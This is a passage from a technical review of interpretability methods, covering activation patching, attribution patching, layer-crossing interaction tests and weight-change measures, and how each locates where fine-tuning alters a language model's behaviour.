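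| Capabilities: JSON extraction, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation | Mostly did not transfer; pronunciation did in part | Had much less effect, except on JSON and parsing when the patch included generated tokens |

Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can write something like a steering signal into the prompt's representations, which activates behaviour the base model can already produce. A new capability would need the tuned weights while the model writes its answer. The scoring may exaggerate this contrast, because an answer with one wrong JSON field counts as a failure, which would hide partial transfer. However, on a continuous measure of next-token predictions, the patched base model also stayed closer to its original behaviour on capability tasks than on the other tasks.

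They extended the patch one token at a time and scored it with the same measure, where 0 means the predictions match the base model's and 1 means they match the tuned model's. With the tuned keys and values in place up to the end of the user's message, Qwen3.5-4B scored only 0.02 to 0.17 on conventions and dispositions. Almost all the shift came from the few template tokens between the message and the answer. In Qwen2.5, tokens in the system prompt also mattered, including part of the model's name.

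These tokens were the same in every training example, which may make them an easy place for fine-tuning to store a general change. A layer-by-layer experiment that patched only the user's words could miss a behaviour that depends on them, whichever layer it patched.

### How the output measure and direction change the ranking

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and tuning raises the logit difference in favour of the right one from −2.5 to 3.5. Each quarter of the layers contributes exactly 1.5. Patching the residual stream from the tuned model into the base model then gives:

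| Layers from the tuned model | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 8% | Wrong |
| First quarter | −1.0 | 27% | Wrong |
| First half | 0.5 | 62% | Right |
| First three quarters | 2.0 | 88% | Right |
| All | 3.5 | 97% | Right |

The four quarters contribute equally to the gain in logit difference, but the second quarter accounts for 40% of the gain in probability, compared with only 10% for the last, and for all of the gain in accuracy. The choice of output measure can therefore produce a peak near the middle by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree, because each component adds to the logits more or less directly.

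Reversing the direction of patching changes the ranking again. As base layers replace the first quarter of the tuned model, then the first half and so on, the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −2.5. The third quarter now causes the biggest drop in probability and makes the answer wrong. By both probability and accuracy, the second quarter ranks first in one direction and the third in the other, although all four contribute equally to the logit difference.

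Zhang and Nanda tested only patching that restores a behaviour and left the comparison with removing it for later work. The comparison matters because the two directions can give different results, as Loos and Eberle found when they tuned a model to answer in German. At every LoRA learning rate they tried, patching the tuned model's keys and values into the base model made it answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. Patching the base model's keys and values into the tuned model stopped the German answers at their usual learning rate, but at a learning rate 20 times higher, the tuned model still answered in German 86% of the time.

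### Gradient estimates

Each patch needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive for small parts. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the patches together. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation in the target changes slightly:

estimated effect = (source activation − target activation) · gradient

As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

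*Edge attribution patching* applies the gradient estimate to connections between components. The exact equivalent, *path patching*, replaces one component's output only in the input to one particular later component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 attention heads and MLPs, with roughly 540,000 connections between them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that an earlier automated search needs a separate forward pass for every connection. The method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses gradients to score all the connections and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

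The estimate assumes that the output measure keeps changing at its initial rate. In the example above, the probability of the right answer starts at 8%, where it rises by about 7 percentage points per unit of logit difference. For the full change of 6 units, the estimate is 42 points, but the actual rise is 89. Averaging the gradient over several partial patches between target and source reduces this error.

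The estimate can also miss an effect. If a behaviour depends on two parts together, a small change in either one may do nothing, in which case both gradients are zero even though replacing both parts switches the behaviour on. The choice of measure can cause the same problem. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, because the unpatched run's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Researchers comparing two models can avoid this by measuring the base model's divergence from the tuned model.

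Sun and colleagues used a similar estimate for weights, multiplying the change in each weight by its gradient. They compared the 20 highest-ranked heads and 1,000 highest-ranked neurons with those from real transplants:

| Model | Shared heads | Shared neurons | Time for neurons, real transplants | Time for neurons, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
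| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

They use the estimate mainly to select neurons, then test the best candidates with real transplants. This removes false positives but can't recover important neurons that the estimate ranked too low. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the estimate missed about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

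## When the patched combination behaves like neither model

Even when a patch is run exactly rather than estimated from gradients, a hybrid score between those of the base and tuned models may not measure how much of the change the replaced part carries. The later layers may be receiving states that never occurred in their training, other components may be compensating for the replaced one, or the patch may have activated a path to the output that neither model normally uses.

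### Unfamiliar states

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a patched activation *divergent* if it falls outside the range that the network produces on natural inputs of the intended kind. Such an activation is harmless if the later layers respond as they normally would. It makes the patching result misleading when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the patch.

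Patching can cause problems even within a single model. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the prompt push models outside their usual range, which they suspect makes claims about components unreliable. Heimersheim and Nanda consider patching in activations from a second prompt less risky than replacing activations with zeros.

Patching from a base model into its tuned version inserts states from a different network. But the tuned model's late layers worked on these same base states at the start of post-training. How poorly the states now fit those layers depends on how much the early and late layers have changed since.

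### Components that compensate

When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, a few attention heads copy that name to the output. If researchers disable one of them, a *backup head* that normally does little copies the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues, who estimated that such self-repair makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 10 logits would lower the output by only about 3 logits.

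Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. That helps more with finding a component than with ranking it, because a head that contributes 10 logits but has a backup would rank below a head that contributes 4 without one. The 70% figure also comes from disrupting components within one model. A base layer placed in a tuned model still computes mostly the same thing as the layer it replaces, so there may be less to repair.

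A patch can also err in the opposite direction and recover more than the full effect. This can happen when it transfers the helpful parts but leaves out heads that consistently lower performance. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals the input. The first unit is not connected to the output, the second is connected but always 0, and the third carries the signal.

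Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Replacing the whole hidden layer gives the expected output of 5. Replacing only the component along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch changed the output through the second unit, which no natural input activates, although the result makes the patch appear to have found where the network stores its input.

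They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Replacing all the hidden activations of one MLP at the last token increased the model's preference for the correct name by 8%. Patching a single learned direction within those activations reduced that preference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

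In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. When they applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct unit as well.

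That figure depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, which should strengthen the case according to the reply, brings the output back to 5. The suspicious direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute, because both directions fail under one scaling convention and pass under the other.

The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. The learned direction shifted nearly half of the logit difference but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues think the shift is large for one component, since three such components would change the answer.

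In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a more general check: comparing the effect of any learned part with that of the whole state it belongs to. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a net opposing effect. In the toy network the sum is exact: the suspicious direction contributes +4, the direction perpendicular to it within the first two units −4, and the third unit +4, for a total of 4.

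Training can favour such parts because the usual objective for learning a direction rewards larger effects. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole final state did. Training the direction to match the true effect instead removed most of the excess.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models so that the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. When learned directions succeeded on a gender task, they worked mainly through the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of cases. This shows that a search will use such pathways if they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models.

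Researchers who swap whole layers or the whole residual stream don't search for a direction, so they largely avoid this kind of selection. They still need to know whether a layer's effect depends on which model surrounds it.

### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou tests this with four combinations of early and late layers. Both models continue the same prompt until their top choices for the next token differ. At that position, the score *S* is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Zhou computes it for each combination, written here as *S*(early layers, late layers):

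- Late-layer effect after base state = *S*(base, tuned) − *S*(base, base)
- Late-layer effect after tuned state = *S*(tuned, tuned) − *S*(tuned, base)
- Interaction = late-layer effect after tuned state − late-layer effect after base state

If the interaction is zero, the late layers' changes work equally well on either model's early states. They work better on tuned states if the interaction is positive, and on base states if it is negative. The interaction can be negative when the early and late changes overlap, so that the late changes add little once the early ones are in place.

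The interaction is symmetric, since rearranging the terms gives the same number for how much the early-layer effect depends on the late layers and vice versa. It therefore measures how much the two halves depend on each other, but can't be used to determine which one is responsible.

Zhou tested five base and instruction-tuned pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, splitting each at about 60% of its depth. The 600 prompts covered conversation, formatting and safety. OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics, behaved very differently on mathematical prompts:

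| Models | Late-layer effect after base state | After tuned state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned pairs, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| OpenMath2, mathematical prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

The interaction was positive in all five pairs, from +1.25 for Llama to +2.53 for Mistral. Adding the tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases when they received the base model's state and 51% when they received the tuned model's state. OpenMath2's interaction was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its late layers had a larger effect than those of the instruction-tuned models, but that effect hardly depended on whether the early layers had also had the mathematical training.

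To compare different kinds of training on one base model, Zhou ran seven tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a common set of 1,400 prompts:

| Tuned version | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

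Zhou also trained two versions on ordinary text, one about code and the other about biomedicine. Both measurably learned their subject, but their interactions were almost exactly zero. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical version's interaction reached +0.28. Further training therefore doesn't always produce a large interaction, and the result depends on the prompts. The released versions differ in data, objective and amount of training, so the table can't show which of these matters.

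### The same answers, requested differently

Zhou fine-tuned two base models with LoRA to give answers as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". Both versions trained on the same problems and answers, with the same settings and number of updates, and both used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

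Using codes instead of instructions raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. Across the three training runs on each model, the increase ranged from 3.05 to 9.50 on Qwen and from 2.09 to 6.73 on Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already puts the base model's early layers into a useful state, whereas the tuned early layers first have to interpret a new code.

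On Llama, the interaction was usually negative. It ranged from −6.22 to −3.82 with ordinary instructions and remained at about −2.5 in two of the three runs with codes. In those runs, the tuned late layers still worked better on base states. The experiment therefore shows that the form of the request shifts the interaction, but not that new codes make late layers dependent on tuned early ones.

The size of the shift on Qwen also depends on the scoring. Zhou originally chose the comparison token separately for each version, but the choices matched in only 2 of 468 paired cases. Before combining the results, Zhou switched to a shared comparison token and rescored the one run already affected. If the score uses only the logit of the correct token, the shift on Llama is almost unchanged at +4.13, but the shift on Qwen falls to +2.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

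### Checks and limits of the four-cell test

Patching a model's own states back into it reproduced its logits exactly, so the patching code does not distort the output. The interaction was positive in all five instruction-tuned pairs at every boundary Zhou tested, from 40% of the depth to the last layer. Its average fell from +1.80 when the boundary was at half the depth to +0.34 when only the final layer was swapped. All four combinations used the tuned model's output head, but using the base model's instead gave an average of +1.70, close to the original +1.80.

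The averages above come from the first disagreement between the models, where they differ clearly, so they would overstate the interaction at a typical token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed, the interaction was only 3% as large as at the first disagreement.

Zhou also tested whether these token choices affect the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Meta's Instruct model reached the right answer 74.9% of the time after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's token. The Instruct model wrote the rest of the answer in both cases, so the test doesn't show how a hybrid would behave if it generated a whole answer.

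A positive interaction may arise because training taught the late layers to use something that the tuned early layers supply, or because the late layers work badly on unfamiliar states. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. OpenMath2 and the negative values on Llama show that base states don't always impair tuned late layers, but they don't rule out impairment in the instruction-tuned models.

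### Why shares need not add up

A large interaction makes it impossible to divide an effect among layers in only one way. Suppose the four combinations give these logit differences:

| Early layers | Late layers | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −4 |
| Tuned | Base | −3 |
| Base | Tuned | −1 |
| Tuned | Tuned | +6 |

The total effect is 10. Inserting the tuned early layers into the base model gains 1, and inserting the tuned late layers gains 3, so the two parts appear to carry 10% and 30% of the effect, or 40% in total. Replacing the tuned model's early layers with base layers reduces the effect by 7, and replacing its late layers reduces it by 9. By that measure, the parts carry 70% and 90%, or 160% in total. The totals differ because the interaction between the parts, which is 6, is missing from the insertion total and counted twice in the removal total.

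Residual-stream patching is cumulative, so its shares add up to 100%, but it assigns the whole interaction between the early and late layers to one of the two groups. Patching tuned states into the base model at the boundary between them recovers 10%, which leaves 90% for the late layers. Patching base states into the tuned model at the same point removes 70%, which leaves 30% for the late layers. The late layers therefore rank first in one direction and the early layers in the other. Conversion to probabilities can't explain this reversal, because the score is in logits.

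When researchers transplant the weights of two parts separately, the parts rank in the same order whether they are inserted or removed, because the interaction between them adds the same amount to both. With three parts, the order can change. Suppose the middle part contributes 4 either way, while the other two contribute 3 and 1 when inserted one at a time, but 9 and 7 when removed one at a time. The middle part then ranks first by insertion and last by removal.

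In Zhou's five instruction-tuned pairs, inserting the tuned late layers into the base model gained 0.76 logits on average, but removing them from the tuned model lost 2.44. Researchers who patched in only one direction could report either figure as the late layers' contribution.

### Hybrids outside the range of both checkpoints

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how well base models and their tuned versions could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The score, *d*′, measures how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separates the two kinds of text. It is 0 at chance and negative if the model ranks human texts as more AI-like. To find where tuning changed the answers, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other in two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus.

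On 238 textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered *d*′ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. Splitting Apertus after layer 8 gave the following scores:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Tuned | +0.59 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The last hybrid's *d*′ fell by 0.93, about twice the difference between the two checkpoints. Tuning may have done more damage in the early layers than the finished model shows, with the tuned late layers making up for part of it. Patching could also have disrupted the hybrid, which put only 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the tuned one. With only the first layer tuned, *d*′ rose to +0.73, better than either checkpoint, which is hard to explain if tuning simply damaged the early layers.

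Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside their parents' range. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids on judging whether factual statements are true, which tuning had hardly changed. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range, so joining layers doesn't disrupt every judgment. Laubrock cautions that the models were well above chance on the facts but close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

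The results differed again on short chat messages, where no hybrid fell outside the range of its parent models. Tuning lowered Apertus's *d*′ from −0.23 to −0.73. Putting the first 8 base layers into the tuned model raised it back to −0.27, but putting the first 8 tuned layers into the base model lowered it only to −0.31. It took 16 tuned layers to reach −0.70.

Laubrock also patched the residual stream at selected positions in the prompt. At layer 16 on the summaries, swapping the states of the text changed nothing, while swapping those of the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole difference. In Apertus, the second swap transferred more than the whole difference, as tuned states moved the base model from +0.43 to −0.42. In lower layers, the text states carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

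A second task used negated statements about which country a city is in. Tuning greatly improved several models' answers. In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, and inserting its states for the positions after the statement transferred 37%, for a sum of 119%.

The results for Gemma 3 4B depended even more on the direction of patching. Patching the tuned model's states for the statement into the base model transferred at most 19% of the improvement, but patching the base model's states into the tuned model removed nearly all of it, lowering *d*′ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The transfer estimate is less certain than the removal estimate because the base model put only 19% of its probability on the two answer words.

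## How a single weight change can register in different layers on each measure

A weight change passes through several steps before it affects an answer, and each of the three measurements captures a different step. They would therefore often disagree even without the rounding, small samples and unfamiliar hybrid states that can distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version.

### Inherited and locally written change

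Call the residual stream entering a layer *h* in the base model and *h′* in the tuned model. The layer adds an update to the stream, which is *f*(*h*) with the base weights and *f′*(*h′*) with the tuned weights. A third quantity, *f*(*h′*), is the update that the base layer would compute from the tuned model's stream. Adding and subtracting it splits the difference between the two updates:

*f′*(*h′*) − *f*(*h*) = [ *f*(*h′*) − *f*(*h*) ] + [ *f′*(*h′*) − *f*(*h′*) ]

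The first bracket is the *inherited change*, which comes entirely from earlier layers because both of its terms use the old weights. The second bracket is the *locally written change*, which comes entirely from the layer's own weights because both of its terms use the same input. The split is exact for any kind of layer.

After the layer, the difference between the two streams equals the difference before it plus both bracketed terms. The difference at any depth is therefore the sum of all inherited and locally written changes up to that point, plus any difference in the token embeddings.

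A weight norm measures how far a layer's weights moved, regardless of its input *h′* in the tuned model. A distance or similarity score after layer 20 reflects everything layers 1 to 20 have added. Transplanting one layer's tuned weights into the base model tests the change in what that layer adds, together with the later layers' response to it. The transplanted layer receives the base model's *h* instead of *h′*, so it may add something different than it does in the tuned model. This is one source of the interaction between layers.

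In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) use this split. They run the tuned model and, at every layer, also apply the base layer to the tuned model's stream. They add up the locally written changes at the last token and compare the size of the total with that of the base layers' updates. These changes affect behaviour, since enlarging them by 25% in every layer raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

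The weights are the same for every prompt, but the change each layer writes locally depends on the prompt. The TuCo score was higher on chat messages than on web text, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

Comparing only the final states can also be misleading. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. At first, the final states of the base and tuned models became more alike even though the TuCo score rose, which means fine-tuning was contributing more inside the network.

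### How inputs weight the change

Suppose that tuning changes one matrix by *D*, and that the matrix receives the input vector *z*. Its output then changes by *Dz*. The average squared length of this change over many inputs is:

E‖*Dz*‖² = tr(*D S D*ᵀ), where *S* = E[*z z*ᵀ]

Here E is the average, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *S* is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose diagonal holds the mean square of each coordinate. If all input directions are equally strong and uncorrelated, *S* is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm. Otherwise, the Frobenius norm can put weight changes in the wrong order.

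Suppose one input coordinate has a mean square of 100 and another has a mean square of 1. A weight change of 0.1 on the first alters the output by about 1.0, while a change of 0.5 on the second alters it by about 0.5, so the change with the smaller norm has twice the effect. The mean square also includes the constant part of the activations, which CKA removes by centring.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured this effect for quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. (This is a different Zhou from the author of the four-cell test.) They split the error in each output into three factors: the size of the weight error relative to the weight, the strength of the activations along the original weight, and their strength along the error. For a given quantized model, the relative weight error was the same for language modelling,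 commonsense questions and mathematics. The two activation factors varied between tasks, especially the strength along the error, so the same weight difference caused larger output errors on some tasks than on others.

Unlike rounding errors, the weight changes from tuning tend to match the training inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each example changes a matrix only along the direction of the input it gives that matrix. The changes may therefore have a strong effect on prompts like those in training and little effect on others. Adam weakens the link between changes and inputs because it scales each weight's step separately.

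Weight updates with similar norms can function differently. In Zhou's experiment with ordinary instructions and invented codes, the overall LoRA update on Qwen3-4B had a norm between 9.19 and 9.71 in every run, but the interaction between early and late layers was much larger with the codes.

### What later layers do with the change

A large change in a layer's output has no effect on behaviour if later layers ignore it. Let *g* be the gradient of the behavioural score with respect to the residual stream after the layer. For small changes, the same approximation as in attribution patching gives:

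effect of the layer on the score ≈ *g* · (locally written change)

We sum the dot product over all token positions. A change of length 10 written at right angles to *g* has no first-order effect on the score, while a change of length 0.1 along *g* raises it by 2 if *g* has length 20. Adding the products for all layers approximates the total effect of tuning. This sum doesn't require a separate term for inherited changes, because *g* already includes how later layers respond to what earlier ones write.

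A behavioural score covers one aspect of the output. To measure any change in the predicted probabilities, researchers can use the KL divergence between the base and tuned models. Its gradient is zero when the weights are identical, so for small changes the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*F δ*

Here *δ* is the vector of all the weight differences, and *F* is the *Fisher information matrix*, the average outer product of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Including *F* makes the norm larger for changes that the output is more sensitive to. A tiny rescaling that leaves every output the same has a positive plain norm but adds nothing to this *Fisher-weighted norm*.

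If a matrix's inputs are roughly independent of the gradients at its output, its own contribution is about ½ tr(*G D S D*ᵀ), where *G* is the second-moment matrix of those gradients. This combines the size of the weight change (*D*), the strength of the inputs (*S*) and the sensitivity of everything downstream (*G*). The Fisher matrix *F* also contains terms that link different layers, so even the Fisher-weighted norm doesn't always divide neatly into one share per layer.

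In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested how well several of these quantities predict a side effect of tuning. They pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it only on digits, and measured how much of its skill with clothing it lost. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each quantity explained, using a quadratic fit:

| Quantity | Share explained |
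|---|---|
| KL divergence of the outputs on the new task | 96% |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 58% |
| Activation change (Euclidean distance) | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones caused forgetting. The Fisher-weighted norm predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm, possibly because the changes were too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

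Output divergence looks less reliable in language models. The same quadratic fit explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Both papers compare whole models, so they don't show how well any of these quantities would rank layers.

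### A three-layer example

The three measures can disagree completely even in a network with three layers. In one example, the residual stream has four coordinates, (*x*, *s*, *u*, *y*). The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the other three start at 0, and the final value of *y* is the output.

- Layer 1 adds *w* times *x* to *s*. Tuning raises *w* from 0 to 0.1.
- Layer 2 adds *v* times *u* to *x*. Tuning raises *v* from 0 to 5.
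- Layer 3 adds 20 times *s* to *y*. Tuning leaves it unchanged.

In the base model, *s* and the output both stay at 0. In the tuned model, layer 1 sets *s* to 0.1*x*, layer 2 adds nothing because *u* is 0, and layer 3 turns *s* into an output of 2*x*. For *x* = 1, the stream ends at (1, 0, 0, 0) in the base model and at (1, 0.1, 0, 2) in the tuned model.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
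|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight change | 0.1 | **5** | 0 |
| Input-weighted weight change | **0.1** | 0 | 0 |
| Locally written change | **0.1** | 0 | 0 |
| Inherited change | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Distance between the streams after the layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | **2.00** |
| Cosine similarity after the layer | 0.995 | 0.995 | **0.447** |
| CKA after the layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect recovered by transplanting the layer's weights | **100%** | 0% | 0% |
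| Effect recovered by patching the stream after the layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Layer 2 has by far the largest weight change, but its input is always zero, so the change has no effect. Layer 3 has the same weights in both models but shows the largest activation change because it multiplies the small difference it receives by 20. Transplanting weights identifies layer 1. The gradient formula does too, since layer 1's output change of 0.1 times a downstream gradient of 20 is 2.

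Patching the residual stream after any layer recovers all of the behaviour because the stream accumulates the updates from earlier layers, and the whole increase in recovery comes at layer 1. Patching only the update that layer 3 adds to the stream would also recover 100%, even though tuning never changed that layer. Disabling layer 3 would make the tuned model lose the behaviour, so the layer is necessary for computing the answer even though tuning made the difference elsewhere.

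CKA stays at 1 because every activation vector is *x* times some fixed vector. Tuning rotates and lengthens that vector, but neither change affects CKA. CKA is the same after every layer only because the example is so simple. If the stream also had an unrelated coordinate that was randomly 1 or −1, CKA would stay above 0.999 after layers 1 and 2 and fall to 0.83 after layer 3, so it would agree with the distance.

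Layer 2 is artificial too, since gradient descent would not change *v* if *u* were always zero. In a real model, *u* might be active on programming questions but inactive on the harmful requests that researchers use to test refusal. The large change in layer 2 would then be a real effect of training, but unrelated to refusal.

### Why similarity tends to fall with depth

A change in activations inherited from earlier layers can persist to the output. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) shows this in OPT-2.7B, an older open language model, by quantizing one layer at a time and leaving all later layers at full precision. Relatively large errors from early layers stayed about the same size in proportion to the activations through the rest of the network.

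If tuning changes every layer equally, the differences accumulate. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a change of length 1 to the residual stream and later layers pass it on unaltered. The distance between the original and tuned models' residual streams ends at 32 if all the changes point in the same direction, and at √32, or about 5.7, if their directions are unrelated. Either way, the distance is largest at the end, although no layer changed more than any other.

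Later layers can also amplify a difference. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives an upper limit on the final difference between an original and a quantized network. The limit is the sum of every layer's local error, each multiplied by (1 + *K*) for every later layer, where *K* limits how strongly a layer's update reacts to a change in its input. If *K* is 0.1 in all 32 layers, an error in the first layer can grow up to 19-fold, while an error in the last layer can't grow. A large difference near the output could therefore come mostly from early layers. The actual difference may be smaller than this limit because errors may partly cancel.

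The length of the residual stream matters as well. Suppose each base layer adds an update of length 10 in an unrelated direction, so that the stream grows from 10 after the first layer to 57 after the last. If the changes from tuning also have unrelated directions, their total grows from 1 to 5.7. The raw distance rises almost sixfold, but it stays at 10% of the stream's length, and cosine similarity remains about 0.995. If the changes share a direction, the distance reaches 57% of the stream's length and cosine similarity falls to about 0.87. (Both figures assume that the changes are at right angles to the stream.)

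Tuned behaviours often involve a shared direction, so a gradual fall in similarity is plausible even for an evenly spread change.

### Measurements of the accumulation baseline

Quantizing a whole model provides a rough baseline because it changes weights throughout the network without teaching the model anything. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen3-32B to four bits in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights was about 0.9955, a relative change of roughly 9%. They then compared the residual streams of the two versions on the same text.

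In a copy of the network with random weights, the difference grew through all 64 layers. Based on the reported growth rates, the raw difference was about 28 times as large at the end as after the first layer, and the relative difference about 3.5 times as large. In the pretrained network, the relative difference stopped rising in the later layers. The final raw difference was 5.5 times smaller than in the random network, although rounding had changed the weights by almost the same amount in both networks.

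The pretrained network did better mainly because the error that a layer adds tends to point against the error already in the stream. The added error includes both inherited and locally written change. Chen and colleagues write *d* for the difference entering a layer and Δ*u* for the difference in its update, and use an exact identity:

‖*d* + Δ*u*‖² − ‖*d*‖² = ‖Δ*u*‖² + 2 *d* · Δ*u*

The last term is negative when the two errors oppose each other. In a similar calculation for the squared relative difference, this opposition offset 63% of the growth that the added errors would otherwise have caused. The stream's increasing length offset another 18%, mostly in the later layers. Removing the opposing part from the errors added in layers 17 to 48 made the final relative difference 2.94 times as large.

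An evenly spread, untrained change therefore need not make a pretrained model's similarity profile fall all the way to the output. If a tuned model's profile does keep falling, tuning may have changed the late layers more, or the late layers may amplify a trained change where they would dampen a random one. Rounding can't distinguish these explanations, because training coordinates the weight changes, and the network may not dampen coordinated changes as it does random ones.

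Even two measures of activation change can have different profiles. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) recorded how similarly models represent each pair of 171 emotions, and how much instruction tuning changed this pattern. The change grew with depth in all three model sizes:

| Model size | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
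| 2 billion parameters | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| 9 billion | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
| 27 billion | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| 27 billion, without the last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

The average shift in the activations did not grow steadily with depth. In the largest model, the rise in the late layers came entirely from the last two. Without those two, the activations shifted less in the last third of the layers than in the first third, so gradual accumulation can't be the whole explanation for that model.

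### Small weight changes and toxicity

The best-known example of a small weight change with a large effect on behaviour comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its general language quality hardly changed.

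The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model, which still allows a relative change of about 14%. The average norm difference is stronger evidence that the weights changed little. It was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the matrix that converts the final state into token scores, where it was below 0.001.

Lee and colleagues identified MLP neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron has an input vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. DPO barely changed either vector, but the neurons activated less because many small changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the stream reaching them. In the terms used above, the change in the toxic neurons was mostly inherited.

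In the layers just before the toxic neuron being examined, most of the output vectors moved in the opposite direction to the residual stream's shift. These changes still pushed the stream in the direction it shifted, because most neurons in GPT-2 have a slightly negative activation when they are inactive, which reverses the sign of what they add. The weights alone were therefore not enough to work out which way the changes pushed the stream; the activations were needed too.

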